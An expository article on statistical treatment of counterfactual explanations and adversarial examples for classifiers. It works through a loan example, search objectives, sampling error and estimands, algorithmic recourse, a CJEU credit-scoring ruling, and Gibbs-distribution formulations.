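# Statistical Frameworks for Counterfactual and Adversarial Explanations

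## Counterfactual and adversarial explanations, and what statistics asks of them

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input would have had to differ for a machine learning model to give a different output. In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) gave the example of a bank that refuses a loan to an applicant earning £30,000 a year and adds that it would have offered the loan at £45,000. Adversarial explanations come from research on how to fool models. They use a search to find a small change to an input that strongly affects the model's output, and this change shows what the model's decision depends on.

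People may act on such statements. An applicant could spend two years trying to reach £45,000, and it matters to her whether the figure would have been £41,000 or £52,000 if the bank had built its model from a slightly different set of past customers. Statisticians have routine methods for estimating this kind of variation in an average or a regression coefficient, but those methods do not carry over directly to the result of a search.

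### A refused loan and the nearest approved one

Most of this work concerns classifiers. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning* (Verma, Dickerson and Hines, 2020), a review of 39 papers, describes a classifier as a function learned from data that maps the features of a case (the quantities recorded about it) to a label such as "approve" or "refuse". Many classifiers compute a number, called the score, and compare it with a threshold. The inputs at which the decision switches form the decision boundary.

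Take a lender whose model uses only income and savings. Both are standardised, so that 0 is the average among past applicants and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The model computes

score = −1 + 1.0 × income + 0.5 × savings

and the lender approves at a score of 0 or more. The decision boundary is then a straight line. An applicant who is average on both counts sits at (0, 0), has a score of −1 and gets a refusal. Her record is the factual input, the one whose prediction needs explaining, and any other pair of values is an alternative input.

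The nearest approved point in Euclidean distance is (0.8, 0.4), which is 0.894 away from her. If distance is instead the sum of the absolute changes, the nearest approved point is (1.0, 0), at a distance of 1.0, and (0.8, 0.4) is 1.2 away. A unit of income raises the score twice as much as a unit of savings, so the shortest change under this second distance raises only income. The lender could correctly tell her either to raise her income by one standard deviation and leave her savings alone, or to raise both by less.

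With two features and a straight boundary, geometry gives the answer. For a neural network someone has to search for it, and Wachter and colleagues wrote down the objective that most people start from. Call the factual input x, the alternative input x′, the model's output f, the desired output y′ and the distance d. The search looks for the x′ that minimises

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where λ is a positive weight. The first term penalises an alternative that misses the desired output, and the second penalises one that lies far from the original. The model itself stays fixed throughout. Wachter and colleagues solve the problem for some value of λ, raise λ, and repeat until the output is close enough to y′.

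In the loan example, with squared Euclidean distance and a desired score of 0, a weight of λ = 1 gives the point (0.44, 0.22), whose score is −0.44. At λ = 10 the score is −0.07, and at λ = 100 it is −0.008, which is still a refusal. For any finite weight the search stops short of the boundary, because close to it, moving further adds more to the distance term than it removes from the penalty. Verma and colleagues also give the constrained version, which minimises distance subject to f(x′) = y′, and they call a counterfactual valid if the model puts it in the desired class. Anyone who uses the penalised version has to check validity separately.

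The objective for a neural network usually has several local minima, so Wachter and colleagues start the search from several random points and keep the best result (they suggest offering the others as additional counterfactuals). Two runs on the same model and the same person can therefore give different answers because their starting points differ. The answer also depends on the choice of distance, and in real examples much more than in the loan example. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades and looked for changes that would give one student, with a grade-point average of 3.1 and an entrance exam score of 39.0, an exactly average prediction. With plain squared distance, the search cut the grade-point average to 1.5 and barely changed the exam score. With absolute changes, each divided by the typical spread of its feature, it left the grade-point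 average unchanged and lowered the exam score to 34.0.

### Small changes that fool a model

Four years earlier, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) had set up almost the same search for a different purpose. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, and approximated the solution with a penalty much like the one above. For every network and image they tried, they found a hard-to-see change that made the network misclassify the image. They named the altered images adversarial examples.

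Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple account of why such changes exist. If a linear score has n weights of average size m, moving every feature by a tiny amount ε, up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the score by εmn. The effect grows with the number of features even though each feature moves only by ε, and an image has hundreds or thousands of pixels. On a simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, these perturbations raised the error rate from 1.6 to 99 percent. In the loan example, the same method has to add two thirds of a standard deviation to both income and savings before the decision switches. That change is large enough to notice because the example has only two features.

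An adversarial example can serve as an explanation because it shows which features have to change, and by how much, to alter the prediction. *Explainable Information Retrieval* (2022), a survey, describes it this way and adds that an adversarial example is meant to deceive a model, whereas a counterfactual is meant to give a person recourse, a change she can make to get a better decision. *EMAP* (2019) argues geometrically that the smallest perturbation that flips the decision points toward the nearest decision boundary, so the features it changes most are the ones that supported the original decision.

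Visual counterfactuals and adversarial perturbations look quite different. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) requires a visual counterfactual to change something meaningful in the picture, whereas an adversarial perturbation is often barely visible and can resemble random noise. Wachter and colleagues nevertheless called the smallest label-changing perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name", provided one chooses the right distance measure. Whether the two are the same thing is still in dispute.

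A perturbation that looks like noise explains little to a person. Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019), in *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, agreed that this was true of ordinary networks, so they trained networks to resist small perturbations. Only a more substantial change would then move the output. They also fixed the size of the change and searched for the one that moved the output most, instead of fixing the desired decision and minimising the size of the change. With a budget of 0.5 in Euclidean distance, the loan applicant would move to about (0.45, 0.22). She would still be refused, but the direction of the move shows that income counts for twice as much as savings.

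The pictures that Woods and colleagues obtained are much easier to read than noise. When they pushed a photograph of a sandwich towards the class "donut", the search put a hole where the bun had a wrinkle. But making the networks robust reduced their accuracy. One of them classified 68.4 percent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 90.9 percent for another group's network, which was also trained to resist perturbations but failed at smaller ones. A readable explanation of the more robust network may not help explain the more accurate one. The search also added legs and something like a saddle when they pushed the same sandwich towards "horse". A search of this kind always returns something and has no built-in way to report that there was nothing to find, which is what a statistical test does elsewhere.

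### What a statistician would ask for

A statistician first asks what quantity a number estimates. This target quantity, or estimand, is fixed but unknown, for instance the average income of everyone who might apply to the lender. An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess at the target, such as averaging the incomes of the 100 people who did apply.

Another 100 people would have given a slightly different average. This variation is sampling error. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the estimator over repeated samples, measures its typical size. If incomes have a standard deviation of £10,000, the average of 100 independent incomes has a standard error of £10,000/√100 = £1,000.

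A confidence interval is a range computed from the data by a procedure whose ranges contain the target in a stated share of repeated samples, called the coverage. A 95 percent interval around an average usually extends about two standard errors to either side. The 95 percent describes the procedure, not any particular interval. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) count the belief that a given interval contains the parameter with 95 percent probability among the common errors of applied statistics.

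When no formula for the standard error exists, analysts often use the bootstrap. They draw a new sample of the same size from the data, with replacement, so that some people appear more than once and others not at all, and compute the estimate again. After a few hundred repetitions, the spread of the estimates shows roughly how large the sampling error is. The method is so convenient that it is easy to forget it is valid only under certain conditions.

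### An explanation that fits

All this applies without much trouble to some explanations. Ghidini (2024), in *Statistics and explainability*, complained that explanation methods tend to come without a precise definition of what they compute, without convergence results and without any measure of uncertainty. Her remedy is to define the explanation as a statistical quantity in the first place. She perturbs one feature, by adding noise or by shuffling its values among the cases, records how much some summary of the model's output changes, and takes the expected value:

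importance of feature j = E[ d( s(Xⱼ), s(X̃ⱼ) ) ]

Here Xⱼ is the feature, X̃ⱼ is its perturbed version, s is a summary of the model's output, and d is a measure of difference. As Ghidini says, this is a new use of an old idea, the variable importance measure.

For the loan model, let s be the score and d the squared difference, and replace each applicant's income with that of another randomly chosen applicant. Replacing one standardised income with an independent one changes the score by an amount with mean 0 and variance 2, so the importance of income is 2.0. Savings has half the weight, so its importance is 0.5. Both are target quantities because the model and the population of applicants determine their values.

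The estimator is an average over observed applicants, so it approaches the target as the number of applicants grows, by the law of large numbers. By the central limit theorem, its error is approximately normal in large samples if the averaged terms are independent and have finite variance. If incomes follow a normal distribution, 100 independent pairs of incomes give a standard error of about 0.28 and a 95 percent interval of roughly 2.0 ± 0.55, and 10,000 pairs shrink the interval to 2.0 ± 0.055. Ghidini invokes both theorems under regularity conditions, but leaves proofs of asymptotic normality for the estimators used in practice to later work and recommends the bootstrap where no such proof exists.

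With this definition, one can also simulate data for which the true importance is known and check whether a method recovers it, or test the hypothesis that a sensitive attribute such as gender has no importance.

Ghidini lists a statistical framework for counterfactual and adversarial explanations among the problems her proposal leaves open. She writes in her closing discussion that defining their statistical counterparts is "neither straightforward nor immediate", but does not explain why.

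### An average and a search

A good part of the reason is that the importance of income (2.0) is an average over a distribution, while the nearest approved point (0.8, 0.4) is the result of a search around one person. Every applicant in the sample contributes one term to the average, and high and low terms cancel, so the estimate stabilizes. The other applicants contribute no terms to the search, so its result does not benefit from this cancellation.

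If the lender's model is taken as given, a counterfactual has no sampling error, because the nearest approved point follows exactly from the model. The sampling error comes from the weights 1.0 and 0.5, which the lender estimated from past customers. Other customers would have produced other weights. Ghidini sets model uncertainty aside as something to deal with before the explaining begins. That is defensible for an average importance, but for a counterfactual it leaves out most of what a statistician would want to measure. An earlier paper by Bordt's group, *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), argues that the exact shape of a learned decision boundary is to some extent arbitrary, and that explanations which depend on that shape are therefore arbitrary to some extent too. Two models can treat an applicant the same way and still yield quite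 different explanations for her.

A quantity defined as an average can also entirely miss what a search finds quickly, because the two respond to different parts of the input space. Goodfellow and colleagues note that random noise with mean zero has, in expectation, no effect on a linear score. If we add such noise to the loan applicant's income and savings, her score stays at −1 on average, although approval is less than one unit away. Szegedy and colleagues compared random noise with search on handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels that run from 0 to 1, left the digits hardly readable, yet the classifier still got 51 percent of them right. Perturbations found by search were about one sixteenth as large and reduced the accuracy to zero. They describe adversarial examples as occupying low-probability pockets that random sampling around an image hardly ever hits,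 so enlarging the sample does not help much.

The smallest perturbation may not be unique, unlike an expected value, which is a single number if it exists. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledge that several perturbations may tie for smallest, and they pick one arbitrarily. An estimator can hardly converge to "the" nearest point when there are two of them. Difficulties of this sort also cause the usual confidence intervals to fail.

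Counterfactuals still fall within statistics. Bordt and colleagues propose that every explanation computed after training is a statistic of a function. Such a statistic takes a function and, if needed, a probability distribution and a particular input, and returns a few numbers, much as a mean or median reduces a whole distribution to one. Their examples include SHAP values, which assign each feature a share of the prediction by averaging over a distribution, and the closest point with a different label. The formula for the closest point, however, does not use the distribution. Anyone who wants to make a probability statement about a counterfactual therefore has to choose a reference distribution, which is the distribution over alternative inputs to which the statement refers, and defend that choice.

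Bordt and colleagues say that a statistic has an interpretation if it makes an intuitive question precise and the link between the two is clear. Feature attributions such as SHAP mostly fail this test, because the various methods are all said to measure importance but give very different results. Counterfactual explanations pass because they show what would need to change to get a different prediction, though only for a single case. They therefore have a clear meaning but lack the standard theory that applies most readily to averages, which are often hard to interpret. Calling a counterfactual a statistic of a function does not supply a standard error either, because the definition takes the function as given. But the function was learned from a training set, so the counterfactual also depends on that data and has a sampling distribution.

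Researchers have begun to work on the gap since Ghidini described it, but *CONFEX* (2025) still found that most counterfactual methods ignore the uncertainty in data and predictions. In *AVCG*, Duell, Jimenez Rodriguez and Albarracin (2026) generate counterfactuals against a distribution of plausible models rather than a single one. *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) derives the usual cost minimisation from Bayesian inference and obtains a posterior distribution over alternative inputs, which it describes "not as an inference about an unknown fact" but as a means of choosing among valid solutions. For a given model, the spread of that posterior therefore shows how many acceptable answers there are and is not a margin of error.

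## Deciding what the explanation is an estimate of

The lender tells its applicant that it would have approved her if her income had been 0.8 and her savings 0.4 standard deviations above average. We can give this statement a margin of error only after deciding what it is meant to estimate. It could be about the model the lender used, the model the lender would have built with unlimited data, or whether the applicant would actually repay the loan. The statement can be correct about the lender's model even if the applicant would not repay the loan with that income and savings.

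### The fitted model, the limit model and the real outcome

If the target is the fitted model, with its weights of 1.0 and 0.5, the explanation has no sampling error, but the search can still go wrong. The penalised search can stop just short of the boundary, at a point the lender would refuse, and any search can return an approved point that is not the nearest one. Running the model on the returned point reveals the first error. It is harder to confirm that no nearer approved point exists. A formula can confirm this for a linear score, but with a neural network, failing to find a nearer point does not prove that there isn't one. More computing time, rather than more customer data, reduces these errors.

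If the lender wants an explanation that does not depend on which customers it happened to have, it can aim to explain the limit model, which the same training procedure would produce from an unlimited number of customers of the same kind. Suppose the limit model's weights are 0.9 and 0.6, with the same constant of −1. Its score at (0.8, 0.4) is −0.04, which is a refusal, and its nearest approved point is (0.77, 0.51). The search made no mistake, but the explanation is wrong because of sampling error. Because the lender does not know the limit weights, it cannot check the explanation by running the limit model and must estimate how far off it may be.

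A larger training set brings the two nearest points closer together, but it does not make the counterfactual reliably valid, because the search puts its answer exactly on the estimated boundary. If that boundary is equally likely to err in either direction, the limit model would reject about half of all such points, regardless of the size of the training set. The target also exists only if training settles on a single model as the data grow. This normally happens with logistic regression, but a neural network may end up as any of several models that predict equally well overall but give different predictions for individual applicants (model multiplicity).

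The target can also be the real outcome that the lender uses the score to predict, which is whether the applicant will repay. An applicant with average income reaches a score of 0 if her savings are two standard deviations above average. Suppose she gets there by borrowing from her brother and keeping the money in her account for the week of the application. The lender approves her, as the explanation predicted, but she is no more likely to repay than before, and the second debt may make her less likely to. Data on past customers would not reveal the mistake, however many there were, if nearly all of those with high savings had actually saved the money. The explanation would also be wrong about the real outcome if she would have repaid the loan without changing anything.

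### What makes an input adversarial

The real outcome also bears on the dispute over whether counterfactuals and adversarial examples are the same thing. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, grants that the same minimisation produces both. (Weighting every candidate by the exponential of minus that objective would therefore give both the same Gibbs distribution.) But he argues that they differ, using the example of an image classifier that is always right. The nearest image to a handwritten 3 that this classifier labels as a 9 is a real 9 that happens to look like the 3. The classifier therefore has counterfactuals, but it has no adversarial examples because it cannot be fooled, so the two terms cannot refer to the same objects.

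His definitions start from an alternative, which for him is any input x′ that gets a different label from the original x. With f for the model and d for the distance, they come to this:

counterfactual: f(x′) ≠ f(x), and d(x, x′) is as small as possible

adversarial: f(x′) ≠ f(x), d(x, x′) < ε, and f(x′) ≠ the true label of x′

A model must misclassify an adversarial input, but it may classify a counterfactual correctly or incorrectly. The two also differ in how close they must be to the original input. An attacker can accept a slightly larger change than necessary, and may even prefer one because it is more likely to fool other models too. A counterfactual must be the nearest alternative because people read every difference in it as a reason. Freiesleben gives the example of a loan applicant whose counterfactual changes her gender along with the features that matter. The model ignores gender,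 but she would conclude that it had counted against her. He considers closeness the less important of the two differences. A counterfactual that is close but not the nearest may still explain something, but an attacker cannot use an input that the model classifies correctly.

Other authors had distinguished counterfactuals from adversarial examples differently. Some pointed to aims, since attackers want changes that nobody notices and explainers want changes to only a few features. Freiesleben replies that aims vary with the user. An applicant may want a counterfactual in order to deceive the bank, and an attacker may want a realistic input. Kieran Browne and Ben Swift had argued that the mathematics is identical and that an adversarial example is a counterfactual whose features, such as pixels, mean nothing to people. Freiesleben responds with counterexamples, citing attacks designed for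 tables of meaningful features and counterfactual images that people can interpret.

The same search mostly returns errors for images and mostly sensible answers for tables. He argues that this is because real images fill a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and images of different classes lie far apart in it. A point close to one image but with a different label is therefore likely to lie where the model has seen no data and extrapolates badly. This is less likely for tables with a few features. The account is plausible, but he offers no measurements to support it and leaves open whether a better distance function for images would produce fewer adversarial examples.

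If he is right about misclassification, we cannot distinguish a counterfactual from an adversarial example using the model alone. We also need the true label of x′, which in most cases nobody has observed. People can judge some images by looking at them. Woods and colleagues built an interface to show people an altered image and ask whether it was unchanged, unclear or no longer in its original class. But nobody can tell from the record (0.8, 0.4) whether its owner would repay. The lender may never have had a customer with those values, and if it refused everyone like her, it never found out whether they would have repaid.

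Lending also fits the definition less well than digits do. Out of 100 applicants at (0.8, 0.4), perhaps 90 would repay, so the point has a probability of repayment rather than a single true label. That probability may also differ between people who have always had these values and someone who has just changed hers, as the brother's money shows. Freiesleben acknowledges that true labels are hard to obtain or unknown. He suggests replacing them with causal knowledge, so that an adversarial input becomes a small change to causally irrelevant features that flips the decision. His example is an applicant who claims two more pets than she has and gets the loan. But causal models are also hard to obtain, and he doubts that they are the right way to describe pixels. Conformal prediction, which attaches coverage guarantees to predictions, can provide information about the true label at a counterfactual,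 but only under further assumptions.

### How alike the two searches are

Comparing the algorithms does not require true labels. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) compares three pairs. The first pair is the penalised search of Wachter and colleagues and an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (C&W). Both add a penalty to a distance, but the C&W penalty drops to zero once the model gives the wanted label. The second pair is the same search and DeepFool, an attack that approximates the model by a linear one, steps to the approximation's boundary and repeats this until the label changes. The third pair is C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, and the natural adversarial example attack (NAE). Both use a generative model, a network that turns short codes into realistic records, and look for the nearest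 code whose record gets a different label.

For a linear score with weights w, the first two comparisons come down to a few lines of algebra. Let m be the gap between the target score s and the present score f(x), and let λ now multiply the squared distance and not the penalty, as it does in their paper. Every method moves the input in the direction of w, by these amounts:

penalised search: m w / (λ + ‖w‖²)

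C&W: c w

DeepFool: −f(x) w / ‖w‖²

Here c is the weight on C&W's penalty. In the loan example ‖w‖² is 1.25 and m is 1, so DeepFool goes straight to (0.8, 0.4), and C&W reaches the same point with c = 0.8. The penalised search approaches that point as λ shrinks towards zero. The methods therefore agree if the target score is 0, c equals m/‖w‖² and λ is negligible.

Pawelczyk and colleagues instead state the last condition as an exact value, λ = ‖w‖²/(‖w‖² − 1), but their derivation loses a factor of 1/λ. For the loan model, their formula gives λ = 5, and the search then stops at (0.16, 0.08) with a score of −0.8. They note that the formula can give a negative value, which a weight on distance should never have. The equivalence still holds as a limit. For C-CHVAE and NAE, the two objectives are identical if both methods use the same generative model and hold no features fixed.

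Away from these conditions, they bound the distance between the two results. For the penalised search and C&W, the bound is

‖ (m/λ) (I − wwᵀ/(λ + ‖w‖²)) − c I ‖ × ‖w‖

where I is the identity matrix. The DeepFool version has f(x)/‖w‖² in place of −c. For the generative pair, the bound is L(r₁ + r₂), where r₁ and r₂ are the distances in code space at which the two searches succeeded and L is the most by which the generative model can stretch a distance.

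Experiments on real data showed no violation of any bound. This confirms the algebra but is weak evidence that the methods give similar results, because the bounds can be very loose. In the loan example with λ = 0.1 and c = 0.8, the two results are 0.07 apart and the bound is about 10. The matrix norm also counts the direction at right angles to w, in which neither method moves. As λ goes to zero, the bound grows without limit while the actual distance shrinks to zero. The bound for the generative pair would hold even if the two searches had gone in opposite directions.

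The measured agreement is more informative. Pawelczyk and colleagues used three standard datasets: Adult (48,842 people, predicting whether income exceeds $50,000), COMPAS (10,000 defendants, predicting release on bail) and German Credit (1,000 credit applications). On each they trained a logistic regression and a small neural network, and then applied all the methods to people in the test set with an unfavourable prediction. For each person they ranked the features by how much each method changed them and computed the rank correlation between methods, which is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. The averages for the neural networks on two of the datasets were:

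| Attack | Penalised search, COMPAS | C-CHVAE, COMPAS | Penalised search, Adult | C-CHVAE, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.93 | 0.63 |
| NAE | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.98 |

A counterfactual method thus agrees better with an attack of its own type than with attacks of the other type. On German Credit, C-CHVAE reached 0.99 with NAE for both models, but only 0.52 to 0.72 with the other two attacks. Among the counterfactual methods, the penalised search also most often returned nearly the same point as C&W and DeepFool.

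Some of this agreement comes from the experimental set-up. C-CHVAE and NAE shared one trained generative model. The experiments let every feature change, including ones like age that real recourse methods usually hold fixed. Rank correlation also ignores the size of the changes, so two perturbations can agree perfectly even if one is twice as long as the other. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that an output is an explanation just because an explanation algorithm produced it.

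Pawelczyk and colleagues end by asking whether decision makers who issue counterfactuals are tricking their own models. Their experiments cannot settle this because nobody knows the true labels of the altered records. For a lender, the answer depends on whether people who follow the explanation go on to repay.

### Explanations made from attacks on robust networks

Woods and colleagues gave their attacks a fixed budget because the usual attack stops as soon as the label changes, which is often too early to reveal any recognisable feature. They measured the budget as the root mean square change per pixel value, on a scale where 1 turns a black image white, and set it to 0.075 for the sandwich pictures. Their procedure computes how the probability of a chosen class responds to each pixel and changes the image in the direction that raises that probability. Whenever the perturbation exceeds the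 budget, the procedure shrinks it and continues. Running the procedure in reverse shows what the image would have to lose for the network to become less confident in a class.

Woods and colleagues made their networks robust by adding a term to the training objective that penalises large derivatives of the outputs with respect to the pixels. This reduced accuracy and helped only against sizeable attacks. Their network outperformed the other group's more accurate network once perturbations exceeded about 0.013 on the same scale, a change that people generally cannot see.

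These explanations, and the evidence for them, are about the fitted model. On a network trained to find nodules in chest X-rays, a popular heat-map method highlighted the edge of the nodule, but the perturbation that changed the network's output lay largely elsewhere. Woods and colleagues concluded that the heat map did not show what the network relied on. However, the perturbation may exploit a weakness that plays no part in reading an ordinary X-ray. Both the conclusion and this objection are about what this network computes. A picture in which the attack has strengthened a nodule shows what the network responds to, but not whether the patient is ill or whether a network trained on other patients would respond in the same way.

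The robust networks do make it harder to distinguish counterfactuals from adversarial examples. If a person agrees that the sandwich with a hole is now a donut, the network has classified it correctly, so it is not an adversarial example under Freiesleben's definition, even though an attack produced it.

### Contesting a decision

The choice of target depends on what the explanation is for. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) separates two things a refused applicant may want to know: why the lender refused her, and how she can get the loan in future. If she wants to contest the refusal, she needs an accurate explanation of the model that produced it. Knowing what a better model would have decided may support her complaint, but it does not explain why she was refused.

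The European Union's highest court came to a similar view in a case about a credit score. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. She asked how the firm had reached this result. The Viennese court that referred the case found clear signs that the answer she got was contrary to the facts. According to that court, the information she received, including a score, showed her to have very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. If so, the explanation was badly wrong as an estimate of what the fitted model did.

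In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to automated decisions a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The main purpose of this right is to let them give their view of the decision and contest it. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies it, because neither is concise and intelligible enough.

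The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), comes close to recommending counterfactuals. It says that telling people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result "could in particular be appropriate". This wording does not impose a duty, and the press release does not bind the court. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, on the legal news site Mondaq, interprets the judgment as saying that such an explanation may be sufficient in cases of profiling, which still does not make it compulsory. The press release does not specify which variations to report or how to choose among them, so a lender could apparently report either (0.8, 0.4) or (1.0, 0).

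CK could not run Dun & Bradstreet's model, so she could not check even a simple claim about it. An expert appointed by the Viennese court proposed that the firm also disclose scores computed by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. If a firm objects that such material contains trade secrets or other people's data, the Court of Justice of the European Union requires the firm to give it to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

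### Advice that lasts and advice that helps

An applicant who plans to spend two years raising her income needs to know more than what the old model would have done. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* quotes a definition of recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome "from a fixed model", but lenders retrain their models. The limit model is a better target for her because it does not depend on the accidents of one training set, but using it still means assuming that future customers resemble past ones and that she changes only what the explanation mentions. Freiesleben describes an applicant who needs five years to reach the salary and pay off the debt named in her explanation. By then the bank may refuse her because of her age, or may be using a different algorithm.

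The advice itself can also undermine the model. Suppose the lender tells many applicants that higher savings would get them approved, and many of them temporarily deposit borrowed money in their accounts. Savings then predict repayment less well, and the next model lowers their weight from 0.5 to 0.1. The score of an applicant with average income and savings of 2 falls from 0 to −0.8. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2021) argue in *A Causal Perspective on Meaningful and Robust Algorithmic Recourse* that models trained on people's original features do not generally predict well for people who have changed those features on purpose. Actions that improve the prediction but not the real outcome are therefore neither meaningful nor likely to survive a refit. To make advice meaningful and lasting, they propose recommending only actions that improve both, or, in a simpler version that needs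 certain assumptions, only actions on causes of the outcome.

A year later, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, separated acceptance from improvement. An action leads to acceptance if it reverses the model's decision and to improvement if it reverses the underlying state of affairs. Recommending an action that leads only to acceptance is "fooling the predictor". Improvement can also occur without acceptance. A course in managing debt might make the applicant much more likely to repay, but the lender's model, which uses only income and savings, would still reject her. König and colleagues therefore design a decision system instead of tailoring their recommendations to an existing model. They use causal knowledge to make the system predict accurately both before and after people act on its advice, so that someone who really improves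 can also expect approval. They show that this works if the causal knowledge is correct.

*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) goes further by designing the model and the recommendations together. It builds on performative prediction, the study of predictions that change the behaviour they predict, and works out when a stable combination of model and recommendations exists. According to its theory and experiments, causal recommendations improve the model's accuracy and substantially reduce the incentive to game it.

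Applicants and lenders may want different things. Someone who needs money this month may care only about acceptance, though a loan she cannot repay could leave her worse off than the refusal did. Aiming at the real outcome also requires the most knowledge. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proved that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations linking the features, which are usually unknown. A lender without them can still truthfully tell the applicant that its model would have approved her at (0.8, 0.4), but has no grounds for presenting that as advice.

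## Defining alternative inputs by their distance from the original

To make probability statements about the applicant's alternatives, we need a reference distribution over them. We can build one from the distance d and the loss ℓ already chosen for the search for the nearest approved point, where ℓ measures how badly an alternative misses the desired output. We give alternatives a higher probability the closer they are to the applicant, then lower it for those that miss the desired output. This requires no data on other applicants and no causal knowledge.

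### From a cost to a probability

Each alternative input x′ first gets a weight that falls exponentially with its distance from the factual input x:

prior(x′) ∝ exp( −d(x, x′) )

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", and dividing by the total turns the weights into probabilities. If d is half the squared Euclidean distance, the prior is a standard normal distribution centred on the applicant. If d is the sum of the absolute changes, it is a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. A second factor then brings in the goal:

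posterior(x′) ∝ exp( −η ℓ(f(x′), y′) ) × exp( −d(x, x′) )

The learning rate η sets how strongly a missed goal counts, and at η = 0 only the prior remains. The product of the prior and the factor that penalizes missed goals is a Gibbs distribution. The words "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, where the likelihood of observed data replaces the penalty factor.

For the loan applicant at (0, 0), let the loss be 0 for an approved alternative and 1 for a refused one. Under the standard normal prior, the score of a random alternative has mean −1 and variance 1.25, so the lender would approve 18.6 percent of draws. If η is very large, the refused draws lose all their weight and the posterior is the prior restricted to approved alternatives. Its density is highest at the nearest approved point, (0.8, 0.4), which is 0.894 from the applicant. Its mean, about (1.29, 0.64), is farther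 away, at 1.44, because all the remaining draws lie on or beyond the decision boundary. With η = 1, the refused draws keep 37 percent of their weight, and the lender would approve only 38 percent of posterior draws, compared with 82 percent for η = 3 and 97 percent for η = 5.

Keita Kinjo proved in July 2026, in *A Generalized-Bayes Perspective on Counterfactual Explanations*, that the mode of this posterior (its point of highest density) solves the minimisation problem of Wachter and colleagues. This holds because the density is exp(−(ηℓ + d)), which is largest where ηℓ + d is smallest, and that sum is the objective in their problem with η in place of λ.

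Kinjo regards this equivalence as a theoretical justification for minimising costs. The justification is weak, because the proof uses only that the exponential is an increasing function. The density proportional to exp(−2(ηℓ + d)) has the same mode but is more concentrated around it, so the equivalence does not determine the spread, which is the reason for wanting a distribution.

A variational argument, which Kinjo gives in an appendix, does single out one distribution. Suppose we may choose any distribution q over alternatives and want a low average loss without moving far from the prior. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q ‖ prior) measures how far q has moved. It is the average, under q, of log(q/prior), and it is zero only if the two are equal. We then minimise

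E_q[ℓ] + (1/η) KL(q ‖ prior)

Multiplying by η and collecting the logarithms gives

η E_q[ℓ] + KL(q ‖ prior) = E_q[ log( q / (prior × exp(−ηℓ)) ) ] = KL(q ‖ posterior) − log Z

where Z is the average of exp(−ηℓ) under the prior. Z does not depend on q, and the divergence from the posterior is smallest when q equals the posterior. The Gibbs distribution is therefore the unique best compromise between the loss and the prior.

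This assumes that the Kullback–Leibler divergence is the right penalty. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, defended it for learning about a parameter from data by showing that it follows from requiring two batches of data to give the same result whether used together or in turn. McAlinn and Takanashi (2026), in *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, derived it from a different requirement, that unrelated subproblems should not influence each other's solutions, though only within one broad family of penalties. They also pointed out that someone who cared only about average loss would put all the probability on the best point. The distribution spreads beyond that point only because moving away from the prior is penalized, and the analyst chooses how strong the penalty is.

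### The same distribution as an attack

Three years before Kinjo, Zhang, Zhang and Wischik (2023), in *Constructing Semantics-Aware Adversarial Examples with a Probabilistic Perspective*, had derived the distribution from the adversarial side. They draw adversarial examples from a product of two terms:

adversarial(x′) ∝ exp( −c₂ ℓ(x′, y′) ) × exp( −c₁ D(x, x′) )

They call the first term the victim distribution, after the classifier under attack, and the second the distance distribution. Setting c₁ = 1, c₂ = η and D = d gives the posterior above.

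The derivation adds noise to the penalised search of Szegedy and colleagues, using a method called Langevin Monte Carlo. Each step changes the image slightly to lower the objective, adds a little random noise, and clips the pixels to their permitted range. The noise prevents the search from settling on one image. After many small steps, the fraction of time the search spends near any given image approaches that image's Gibbs probability. The distribution therefore describes the output of this particular random search, not the adversarial examples that attackers actually produce, because most attacks add no such noise and return a single point.

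Counterfactuals and adversarial examples can share a formula, but Freiesleben's definition distinguishes them by whether the model misclassifies the input. Zhang and colleagues found that the classifier's training affects which one a draw is. Samples from the victim distribution of an ordinary digit classifier had only vague shapes, whereas those from a classifier trained to resist attacks were clearly recognisable digits of the target class. Multiplying the second kind of victim distribution by a distance term gave images with traces of both digits. A 3 that has come to look like a 9 no longer fools anyone, so it is of little use to an attacker, but it can serve well as a counterfactual.

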